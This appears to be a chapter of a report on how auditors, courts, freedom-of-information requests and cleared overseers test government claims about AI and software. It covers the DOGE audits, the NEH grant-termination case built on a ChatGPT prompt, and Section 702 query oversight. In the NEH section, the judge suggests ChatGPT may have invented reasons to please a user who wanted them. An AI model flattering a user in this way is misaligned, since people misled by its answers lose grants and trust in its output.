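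Treasury officials said their Privacy Office had agreed that the leak was low risk, but they had no document to confirm it, FedScoop reported. By September 2026, the bureau had implemented none of GAO's six recommendations.

Other parts of the government were much less open. For *DOGE* (2026), an August report on DOGE personnel, GAO asked 25 agencies about staff who had also held posts in the president's executive office. Nine sent details of 64 people, six said they had no such staff, and ten had sent nothing by the 23 July deadline. The Department of Homeland Security answered a day later, six months after the request. Court filings and other public sources revealed six more people whom no agency had identified. These omissions are an example of the incomplete-list problem, and GAO found them because it had an independent source to compare with the agencies' answers.

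The White House said that DOGE staff received the same ethics training as everyone else in the executive office, but it gave GAO no training records. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* contrasted this with the General Services Administration, whose documents showed that only three of its 21 DOGE employees had completed records management training. The White House's statement may still be true, since "receive" could mean only that it offered the training.

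#### Six agencies that withheld records

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a separate report published on 29 September, covers six agencies. Four of them told GAO that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems for managing contracts, grants, personnel and finances. But they supplied too little detail for GAO to establish whether team members could view personal information or change data. The VA and the SBA didn't name any systems.

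The table combines GAO's findings on safeguards with the agencies' reasons for withholding information, as reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) and the blog post *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

| Agency | Evidence of safeguards that GAO received | Main reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Privacy briefing for six team members, security training for four | Requests were redundant and disruptive |
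| Department of Education | Signed security rules from five of six team members | Lawsuits and the privacy of DOGE staff |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | One background check under way and one from 2017 | GAO lacked authority |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | None | GAO lacked authority |
| Small Business Administration | None | None given |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | None | None given |

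DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies had challenged GAO's authority. NOAA objected that the request came from a ranking member, the most senior member of a committee from the minority party. The SEC argued that only a committee or its chair could make such a request.

GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority", and its argument is the stronger one. The law on its evaluations requires it to act when a committee asks, but also allows it to start a review on its own initiative, so it could have done the same audit even if no member of Congress had written to it.

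The consumer bureau complained of a "fishing expedition" and accused GAO of helping a few members of Congress harass it. Requests from one party's politicians can be politically motivated, and answering auditors takes staff time. These concerns are reasons to agree on a narrower request or let auditors read files on site. GAO said it had often obtained this kind of information from the same agencies and kept it confidential, which also weakens Education's argument about privacy.

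Refusing to hand over records doesn't prove that an agency has done anything wrong, since an agency facing lawsuits has some reason to be careful about what it writes down for outsiders. GAO therefore concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" about the safeguards, without saying that the safeguards had failed. Similarly, GAO found that DOGE had not provided enough information to verify 96% of the savings it claimed on its public list, according to MeriTalk (2026).

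The refusals were also selective. VA answered its own inspector general's draft on chatbots in May 2026, but in June it told GAO, according to Bureaucracy Times, that it would not answer the requests about DOGE or explain why. The SBA discussed its AI inventory with GAO but ignored the questions about DOGE. A spokeswoman told NOTUS that the "vast majority" of agencies still cooperate with GAO. Agencies are most likely to shut auditors out when the subject is politically sensitive, as claims about AI in deportations or air strikes are likely to be.

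GAO has no quick way to force an agency to comply. It can sue for records, but in 2002 a federal judge dismissed its best-known suit, over the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to bring it. Congress can issue subpoenas or cut an agency's budget, but the minority party can rarely do either.

### The dismissal of inspectors general

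Agency leaders find it harder to ignore their inspector general than GAO, because the inspector general works inside the agency. However, the president can dismiss most inspectors general. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in short emails that cited changing priorities. He had given Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons for each dismissal that a 2022 law requires.

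Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025, including those of the VA and the SBA. The government argued that the Constitution lets the president remove senior executive officials at will, and that Congress can't limit this power with a notice rule. Trump called such dismissals common. President Reagan did dismiss all the serving inspectors general in 1981, later reappointing some of them, but that was long before the 2022 law.

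In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general had been unlawful. She declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. On that reading, the law requires a president to explain a dismissal but can delay it by only 30 days.

The dismissals did not stop critical audits of AI. The VA and SBA inspectors general were both dismissed, but in 2026 both offices rejected their agency's account of an AI tool. Trump's choice for VA inspector general, Cheryl Mason, had advised the department's secretary before taking the post, so the chatbot report is stronger evidence that the office still works.

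A nervous inspector general's decision not to start an audit is much harder to detect. GAO sometimes leaves a subject entirely to an inspector general, as it did with the central allegation at the Labor Relations Board. If that inspector general does not pursue it, perhaps no other auditor will.

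## Court cases and freedom-of-information requests

Auditors such as GAO have no quick way to make an agency open its files. A US judge can order it to do so and punish officials who refuse, but only if someone sues. People who can't sue, or don't yet know whether they have a case, can ask for records under freedom-of-information laws.

### How a US court tests an agency's account

Most challenges to federal decisions rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets people harmed by a decision ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The judge checks the reasons the agency gave at the time against the administrative record, the documents the agency considered, rather than making the decision afresh. The agency's lawyers can't defend the decision with reasons they come up with later.

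The weakness of this record is that the agency compiles it. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, so they usually accept an agency's word that the record is complete. A challenger who suspects the record omits an AI tool needs clear evidence of the omission, and the best evidence is usually in the missing documents.

A challenger who has enough evidence can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to make the agency complete the record or to allow discovery. The agency may respond by claiming privilege, a legal right to withhold certain documents. Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice. Deliberative-process privilege covers advice and drafts from before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly to each other, and an agency could argue that it also covers a chatbot's recommendations. The agency normally has to list what it withholds in a privilege log, and the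 judge can read disputed documents in private before ruling. (A claim of state secrets is much harder to overcome.)

Since 1941 the Supreme Court has discouraged judges from letting lawyers question senior officials under oath about how they reached a decision. In 1971 it allowed such questions where there is strong evidence of bad faith or where officials recorded no reasons at the time. An agency that keeps poor records of its AI use therefore has a weaker case for shielding its officials from questioning.

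The last step is making the evidence public. US courts presume that the public may read the documents a judge relies on, so a party that wants to keep them secret has to justify the secrecy. Journalists and critics of government agencies can then check evidence that only the two sides had seen.

### Opening the files on the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. From April 1 to 3, 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received emails ending their grants, worth over $100 million in total. One version of the email cited the agency's priorities and "the President's agenda". It did not mention AI or diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). DEI is a label for efforts to include disadvantaged groups, and the Trump administration had ordered agencies to stop funding such efforts. The email ended with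 the name of Michael McDonald, the acting chairman.

In May 2025, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations filed one suit, and the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees filed another. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan combined the suits. Her May 2026 ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives the fullest account of what followed.

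| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Preliminary ruling | Judge suspends the terminations |
| 18 December 2025 | Motion to compel | Judge orders a fuller record and allows discovery |
| January 2026 | Documents and depositions | About 3,700 more documents; four officials testify |
| 5 February 2026 | Privilege dispute | Government must hand over 96 withheld documents |
| 13 February 2026 | Confidentiality dispute | Judge refuses to keep disputed material secret |
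| 6 March 2026 | Publication | Plaintiffs ask for a final ruling and publish their evidence |
| 7 May 2026 | Final ruling | Judge finds the terminations unlawful |
| 6 July 2026 | Appeal | Government appeals |

The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record. (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case history, counts 23 from the NEH.) They included no explanation written at the time of how the grants were chosen, who applied the criteria or what information they looked at, and nothing about generative AI.

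Gaps in the record helped the plaintiffs overcome the presumption of good faith. The record contained so few documents that they could hardly account for 1,400 terminations. It also held only NEH material, although the government's own sworn statements, including McDonald's, showed that DOGE staff had helped choose which grants to terminate. McMahon ruled that the record also had to include what DOGE, the White House budget office and the General Services Administration had produced or relied on. The missing items included a shared spreadsheet that the agencies had used to review the grants together.

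The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, so its original "complete" record had contained less than 1% of the total. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and that the court had received false assurances that the record was complete.

The privilege claims failed too. The government had withheld 96 documents, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse explains that many were messages in which officials who weren't lawyers coordinated their work. DOGE's lawyers were involved in others, but McMahon held that they had no legal authority to represent other agencies. She also refused to keep confidential two staff lists and a text-message exchange from an NEH official's personal phone.

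The plaintiffs put the exhibits and deposition videos online. In March 2026 the court ruled that the plaintiffs could repost the videos because the footage showed public officials acting in their official capacities, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*. Outsiders can therefore compare the officials' recorded answers with the spreadsheets.

### What Fox asked ChatGPT

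Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. Fox marked every grant that the staff had flagged as involving DEI, according to ACLS (2026), which published the exhibits. He then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to terminate among those rated "not applicable".

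Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT, each with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also required ChatGPT to begin with yes or no, explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters, and avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

The government formally admitted that Fox didn't define DEI and wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. It was responding to American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Before a final ruling without a trial, each side lists the facts it considers beyond dispute, and the other side must admit or contest each one. This is an effective way to test a government's account, because officials can't answer a slightly different question from the one asked.

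The prompt was very easy to satisfy, since almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture or history. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a museum's whaling exhibition that promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and for digitising old Boston Pops concert broadcasts.

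McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to please a user who seemed to want them. This is plausible, but the ruling cites no test of it. Running the 1,162 descriptions again with a neutral question and a definition of DEI could test it, though the model may have changed since 2025. The broad wording of the prompt could by itself explain most of the odd answers.

#### How much ChatGPT mattered

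Fox and Cavanaugh put about 1,477 grants on their lists to cancel and spared about 40. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that they ended because of the DEI label, so they cancelled roughly 420 without that label. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), after selecting more than 1,000 supposed DEI grants, they extended the cuts to other Biden-era grants that didn't match the administration's priorities.

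By these figures, even a grant without the DEI label had roughly a 90% chance of cancellation (420 out of 460), so for many grants ChatGPT's answer probably didn't change the outcome, though it did supply the stated reason. In May 2025 DOGE announced on social media that it had cancelled the grants and that future awards would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

An outsider might have concluded from the prompt alone that ChatGPT cancelled the grants, or from the final list alone that it made no difference. The court could judge ChatGPT's role better because it had the prompt, the answers, the lists and the testimony.

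### Who decided

The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the grant descriptions and "inform DEI rationale". They also suggested that any discrimination against particular viewpoints came from the chatbot. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so it was responsible for the results. She compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the software. Her reasoning doesn't depend on how ChatGPT works, so it would apply to any agency.

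She also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had checked whether the answers made sense. They hadn't read the grant applications. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could point to any case in which Fox had disagreed with a yes from ChatGPT and kept the grant. A 100% approval rate proves little on its own, but here the answers included obvious mistakes that a careful reviewer would have rejected. The mistakes about the Roman laws and the Boston Pops concerts in effect tested the reviewers, as planted errors would have, and the reviewers missed them.

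The government's other defence was that McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, had made the final decisions, as the law required. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but also that he hadn't known Fox was using ChatGPT and didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him some of the chatbot's reasons, he agreed that they made no sense or misdescribed the grant.

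Emails from the time contradicted McDonald's account of who decided. On 1 April 2025 he urged Fox to keep the grants whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection with DEI, then added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation. Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the NEH, and DOGE staff had typed in McDonald's signature. Two other NEH officials told grantees in writing that DOGE had ended their awards.

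McMahon concluded that McDonald's name on the letters was "a fig leaf" and that Fox and Cavanaugh were the real decision-makers. Congress had given them no authority over the grants, which alone made the terminations unlawful. She could identify the decision-makers without a trial because a judge may disregard a witness's account when documents overwhelmingly contradict it.

The claim that a person decided was true, but the official whose name was on the letters was not one of the people who decided. Of the three, only McDonald showed signs of real judgment. He noticed wrong recommendations and objected to them, but he couldn't stop the terminations.

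The documents also changed what the court could conclude. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without authority. Ten months later, with a fuller record, she ruled for them on that claim.

#### The ruling and the appeal

McMahon also held that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, because officials had chosen which grants to terminate based on the views they seemed to express and their connection with race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. She ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else.

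The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which was still considering the case in November, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The court may decide the appeal on grounds unrelated to ChatGPT. The government argued before McMahon that disputes about ended grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't set aside an official's decision. If the appeals court agrees, it could overturn McMahon's ruling without any court disputing the evidence about who decided and how.

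The same argument threatens the procedure that made the files available. McMahon ordered the fuller record because the plaintiffs had sued under the APA. By the time of her final ruling, two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that district courts can hear APA claims about ended grants. She left those claims undecided and ruled on constitutional grounds and DOGE's lack of authority instead. In the next grants case, the government could cite the Supreme Court's orders to seek dismissal of the APA claims at the start, before anyone sees more than its first 27 documents.

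### Secret formulas in Houston, Idaho and The Hague

Other courts have dealt with agencies that admitted using software but refused to explain it. Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to judge how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district did not check the scores itself, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them.

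In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find errors in scores that could lead to their dismissal. He didn't order SAS to publish its code, reasoning that if a public body can't make important decisions fairly with a secret formula, the remedy is to stop using the formula rather than to disclose it. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify, but nobody established whether the scores were right.

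In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a judge made Idaho disclose the formula it used to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The state had at first called the formula a trade secret when many budgets fell sharply. After the disclosure, the plaintiffs' experts found serious errors. Their lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union later said that officials had discarded about two-thirds of their historical records because of mistakes in the data, then built the formula on the rest.

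The court ruled in 2016 that the resulting budgets were arbitrary and violated the recipients' right to due process. The formula used ordinary statistics in a spreadsheet and was much simpler than a modern AI system, but the state had not found or corrected the errors before it cut people's budgets. An agency's confidence in its own software is weak evidence that the software works until someone with a reason to look for mistakes has examined it.

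SyRI was a Dutch government programme that combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. When civil-rights groups sued, the judges had to rule without seeing the system. The groups feared that it used deep learning on large amounts of personal data, while the state said it compared data against simple indicators.

The Dutch state refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators used in SyRI, its fraud-detection system, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that it couldn't verify the state's description of the system. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government didn't appeal.

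The court did not have to decide which side was right about deep learning, because the state wanted to use the system and so bore the consequences of making its claims impossible to check. This rule is useful where secrecy and verification conflict, since it gives a government a reason to find some way of showing the evidence. The drawback is that a court may strike down a system that was working as described. The state's worry about fraudsters was reasonable, but it could have looked for ways to let independent experts examine the model in confidence.

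### A body camera in Chicago

Evidence of AI use can also turn up in records made for other purposes. In autumn 2025 journalists and protesters in Chicago sued over immigration agents' use of force, and Judge Sara Ellis reviewed body-camera footage alongside the agents' written reports. One video showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for a use-of-force report, given only a short sentence about the incident and several images.

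Ellis wrote in a footnote to her November 2025 opinion that if agents did use ChatGPT this way, it undermined their credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage. The footage was better evidence than the report because the agent had no chance to edit it, and it showed both his prompt and the events he was supposed to describe.

The video concerns one agent and can't show how many others did the same. It also surfaced by luck. If the agent had written the report at his desk with the camera off, the judge would have had only a well-written report under his name. The day before, an appeals court had suspended Ellis's order restricting the agents, calling it too broad, but that dispute had no bearing on the video.

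### Freedom-of-information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. Most US states and many other countries have similar laws. The table compares a FOIA request with a lawsuit over the decision itself.

| | Lawsuit over the decision | FOIA request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Someone the decision harmed | Anyone |
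| What it can produce | Documents, admissions and testimony under oath | Existing records only |
| First deadline | Set by the judge | 20 working days, often missed |
| Who first decides what to withhold | The agency | The agency |
| How to challenge a refusal | Motion in the same case | Appeal to the agency, then a separate lawsuit |

FOIA has nine exemptions. Five of them are especially likely to affect requests about AI:

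- Classified information, such as the sources that feed a targeting system
- Trade secrets and confidential business information, such as a supplier's source code
- Internal communications that a court would treat as privileged, which may include advice from before a decision
- Personal information, such as the bank data that a fraud checker examined
- Law-enforcement records, if release would reveal techniques that help people evade the law

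An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the court can make the agency list each document it withholds and explain why. But a judge in a FOIA case decides only whether the agency must release a record, not whether what the agency told the public was true.

An agency can also answer that it has no records. The law requires the agency to make a reasonable search, but not to prove that no records exist. A "no records" answer about ChatGPT may mean that nobody used it, that the agency didn't keep the chats, or that the chats are on an employee's phone. In national-security matters, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, so the requester learns nothing about whether anyone used AI.

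#### A minister's chats

Freedom-of-information laws can cover officials' chats with AI. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* published ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained from his department under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked the chatbot why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

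The release of Kyle's ChatGPT prompts showed that officials can find a minister's prompts, and that a department can accept that the public has a right to see them. It couldn't show that these were all of his chats, because the department chose which ones counted as official business. The department also had little reason to resist, because the questions were harmless. Officials would resist a request for the prompts behind a list of deportations much more strongly, and they could cite several exemptions. The magazine also knew what to ask for, because Kyle had already said in an interview that he used ChatGPT.

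#### When a body claims the law doesn't apply

When Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, requested DOGE's records under FOIA, the government refused, arguing that DOGE merely advised the president and so wasn't an agency subject to the law. A district judge allowed limited questioning to find out how much power DOGE had. The government took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which restricted what the group could ask about DOGE's recommendations.

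In a different lawsuit, about access to agencies' data, the government had argued that DOGE was an agency under a law that lets agencies lend each other staff. The judge described DOGE as "not an agency when it is burdensome but an agency when it is convenient".

McMahon used these statements against the government in the humanities case. Its lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", but the emails showed DOGE staff overruling the head of the NEH. They had also said that Congress had not created DOGE, from which she concluded that it had no legal power to end grants. Comparing what an agency tells different courts is an easy way to check its account, since court filings are usually public and lawyers can face penalties for misleading a judge.

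### Why most claims never reach a judge

Many people can't sue in a US federal court because they lack standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The grantees had standing because they had lost money. McMahon dismissed their wider claims about the NEH's closed programmes and lost staff, partly for lack of standing, so the case didn't examine how officials had chosen those cuts. The scholarly associations are appealing that dismissal separately, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

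Secrecy makes it harder to show standing to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups because they couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their own calls. Someone flagged by a secret AI system has the same problem, because they can't get the record in court without first showing the harm that the record would prove.

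Delay can make a correct ruling much less useful. The grantees waited nine months for the documents that mentioned ChatGPT and 13 months for the final ruling. A government shutdown in October 2025 added to the delay because the court's chief judge paused civil cases involving federal agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had taken leave from teaching, as her grant required. The grant ran through 2025 and ended before the government produced the documents.

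That was still quick for a case of this kind. The Idaho litigation took about four years to reach its main ruling, and the Houston teachers settled more than three years after they sued. FOIA suits can be slow too. EFF's suit over the Medicare trial was still producing new records after about half a year.

The humanities case also shows how expensive such litigation can be. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked McMahon to hold back 15% of the grant payments for their fees until the appeal is over. In August she reserved 2.5%, which she considered enough to cover a realistic award. That comes to about $2.5 million if the government pays out the full $100 million. A group of 1,400 grantees backed by national associations can share that cost, but even a small fraction of it would be many times Anna's housing benefit. Someone like her can often realistically get this kind of evidence only through legal-aid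 lawyers or a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected.

Agencies can also end a case before it produces an answer. The Houston settlement protected teachers but left the formula secret. Anna's city could restore her benefit a week before the hearing. She would then have nothing to sue over, and the fraud checker's files would stay closed to the next claimant. Settlements can require an agency to publish its evidence, but the plaintiffs must be willing to insist on it.

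The hardest limit is that people have to suspect AI was used before they ask about it. The termination letters didn't mention ChatGPT. If a grantee had asked whether AI was involved, McDonald could have honestly said no, because he didn't know. A FOIA request to the NEH for records of AI use might have failed for the same reason, since the people who had used it worked for DOGE.

The plaintiffs found the ChatGPT prompt because the court ordered the government to disclose how it had chosen the grants, whatever method it had used. A request that names only ChatGPT misses other tools, and an agency can answer it narrowly. Asking for the lists, spreadsheets, instructions and messages behind a decision can reveal AI use that neither the requester nor the official who signed the letter knew about.

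## Oversight of classified uses by people with clearance

The scholars who sued over the humanities grants could read the officials' emails because none of them was classified. When records concern spying or air strikes, judges usually accept that disclosure would do harm, and agencies can refuse freedom-of-information requests under the exemption for classified material. Many democracies therefore let a few independent people with clearance examine the secret evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

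These cleared overseers may be politicians, judges or full-time inspectors. The public has to trust them instead of the agency, as with the evidence that the Home Affairs Committee kept confidential. The usefulness of this oversight depends mostly on how much of the agency's work the overseers can examine and how much they may publish.

### What overseers can demand and publish

| Overseer | What it can see or compel | What it can publish |
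|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence and armed services committees | Secret briefings, documents and testimony, if necessary by subpoena | Reports and hearings, normally after the agency has removed secrets |
| US intelligence inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Unclassified reports or summaries; Congress gets the secret version |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Government applications, sworn statements and reports of violations | Opinions, after the government has removed secrets |
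| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Records and staff of police and spy agencies | An annual report, from which the prime minister can remove secrets |
| Dutch intelligence review committee (CTIVD) | Direct access to the services' systems, answers from staff, testimony under oath | Everything except state secrets |

An overseer who can only request documents has to know, or guess, that they exist. The Dutch committee, CTIVD, avoids this problem because its staff can search the intelligence services' systems themselves, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). CTIVD also investigated how the civilian service, the AIVD, had handled the case of two suspected leakers at the national counterterrorism office. It found that the AIVD had unlawfully passed personal data to that office by word of mouth and had taken four years to record the disclosure. During those years, an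 inspector who relied on written files would have found no record of it.

The committee judges only whether the services act lawfully, not whether their methods work. In 2025 it also finished an entirely secret report, which it shared in confidence with a parliamentary committee.

In Britain, the most intrusive warrants need approval from both a minister and an independent judicial commissioner, according to a UK government report. *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025), from the Commissioner's office, reports just under 360,000 authorisations across all powers in 2023. Judicial commissioners refused few applications. A low refusal rate could reflect careful applicants or lax checking, and the same is true when officials rarely reject AI recommendations.

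American inspectors general have wide access, but the heads of the CIA and the Defense Department can stop investigations by their own inspectors general to protect vital national-security interests. They must tell Congress if they do.

### How violations under Section 702 became public

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Americans' messages to those foreigners ended up in the same databases, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could search them using an American's name. Each search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The government's claim that its staff followed this rule is a useful precedent for AI because it also concerns what officials did with software and secret data.

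FBI staff must record the queries they make about Americans. Justice Department lawyers audit queries, and since 2024 they have had to review every query about an American. They report violations to the surveillance court, which considers them when it decides whether to approve the programme for another year. The government then removes secrets from the judge's opinion and publishes the rest.

The published opinions have revealed large-scale abuse. According to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the Justice Department judged more than 278,000 FBI queries improper, and the problem peaked in late 2020 and early 2021. The court had rebuked the FBI in 2019 for tens of thousands of improper searches, many of them to vet people who needed access to FBI buildings.

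The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated 18 March and published that September, shows that useful detail can survive redaction. Auditors found that 171 of 19,364 queries in 17 FBI field divisions, or 0.9%, broke the rule. One division made 396 of the queries but accounted for 46 of the violations. Its name is redacted, but readers can still see a serious problem there that the overall rate obscures.

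The records also contained mistakes. In one quarterly report the government counted 2,275 queries about Americans, and 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not being about Americans. The full audit covers the queries that staff label as being about Americans, so it could miss mislabelled ones. The court also described a coding error in a 2020 software update that had stopped the automatic deletion of some emails and chats. As a result, the FBI had wrongly kept about 72 million items.

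#### A tool whose searches nobody counted

The FBI also had a "participants filter" that let an agent reading a foreign target's messages pick a name from a list of people in contact with the target and see that person's messages. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The court ordered the government to find out whether picking a name counted as a query.

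The Justice Department concluded in February 2025 that searches made with the FBI's tool counted as queries. But the FBI had not counted or tracked these queries, and the department had no historical data to determine whether they had followed the rule. The FBI switched the tool off and promised to notify the court if it turned it back on. The public learned of this when the court's opinion was published, more than a year after the department's lawyers found out.

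The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a milder account based on a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency. The blog describes the filter as a dropdown menu that let agents narrow their queries. Agents may have seen it that way, but the Justice Department itself rejected the argument that they were only sorting earlier results.

The filter also shows why a high compliance rate can mislead. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9%, based on queries the FBI had identified as being about Americans and the Justice Department had reviewed. The oversight board counted about 7,400 such queries in 2025, so at that rate roughly 80 would have broken the rule. Suppose another tool had produced 7,400 more queries that nobody counted, and 10% of those broke the rule. The true compliance rate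 would then be about 94.5%, but the official figure would still be 98.9%.

### The opinion of March 2026

The fact sheet is dated 19 March 2026. Two days earlier, the surveillance court had issued a new opinion, which was still not public in late November. Outsiders know about it only through leaks and people who have read it.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, spoke of "major compliance problems" that affected Americans' constitutional rights, CyberScoop reported. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, read the opinion and wrote that it raised "serious concerns" about the FBI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). In unclassified talking points obtained by The New York Times, the administration told Congress that the court had ordered agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" (quoted in The American Prospect, 2026). The Justice Department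 is appealing.

Agreement between a Democrat and a Republican is some evidence that the problems are serious. But Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, also had access to the opinion, and in June he urged the administration to find other ways to collect the intelligence if the law lapsed. The public can't tell whether Cotton thinks the violations are minor or the programme is worth continuing despite them.

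Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, asked the administration in April to publish the opinion within 15 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The law requires the government to publish significant opinions within 180 days. In 2025, the government met that deadline with two days to spare. This time it missed the 13 September deadline, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argued that the administration was breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November.

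Congress has had to debate the programme without a public version of the court's criticism. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but surveillance can continue until the court's approval expires in March 2027. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), supporters of the programme were trying in November to revive it through the annual defence bill, before the arrival of a Democratic majority that would probably reform it.

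### Proposals for AI under Section 702

Concern that AI could help the government analyse sensitive personal data also came up in the renewal debate, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reported that members of Congress and civil-society groups had warned that AI would amplify mass surveillance unless Congress reformed the law.

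ARI supports Senator Ron Wyden's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which would require reports to Congress on sensitive queries. Another bill, H.R. 8512, would guarantee members of Congress and their staff access to the surveillance court's proceedings. It would also require GAO to audit targeting and technical procedures within a year, according to the summary on Congress.wiki.

Measures like these would cover AI mainly through the queries it makes, so their effect depends on what counts as a query. Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant who has been in contact with a foreign arms dealer. The assistant might run 200 searches, 30 of them on Americans' names, and return a single paragraph. If the system logs only the analyst's question, auditors will see one query about a foreigner. To prevent a repeat of the filter problem, the law would have to count each of the assistant's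 searches as a query and require a logged reason for it.

### Secret evidence in court

A US agency facing a civil suit can claim the state-secrets privilege. The head of the department formally states that disclosing certain evidence would endanger national security, and the judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of that. If there is, neither side can use the evidence, however badly the other side needs it. The judge may dismiss the case if it can't proceed without the evidence or if continuing would risk exposing the secret.

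The leading case on the state secrets privilege concerned a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, claiming that the aircraft had been testing secret equipment, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the privilege without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. The families went back to court and lost, partly because the judges thought the original claim could have been made in good faith. The privilege can therefore exempt an agency's claim that something is secret from the checks applied to its other statements.

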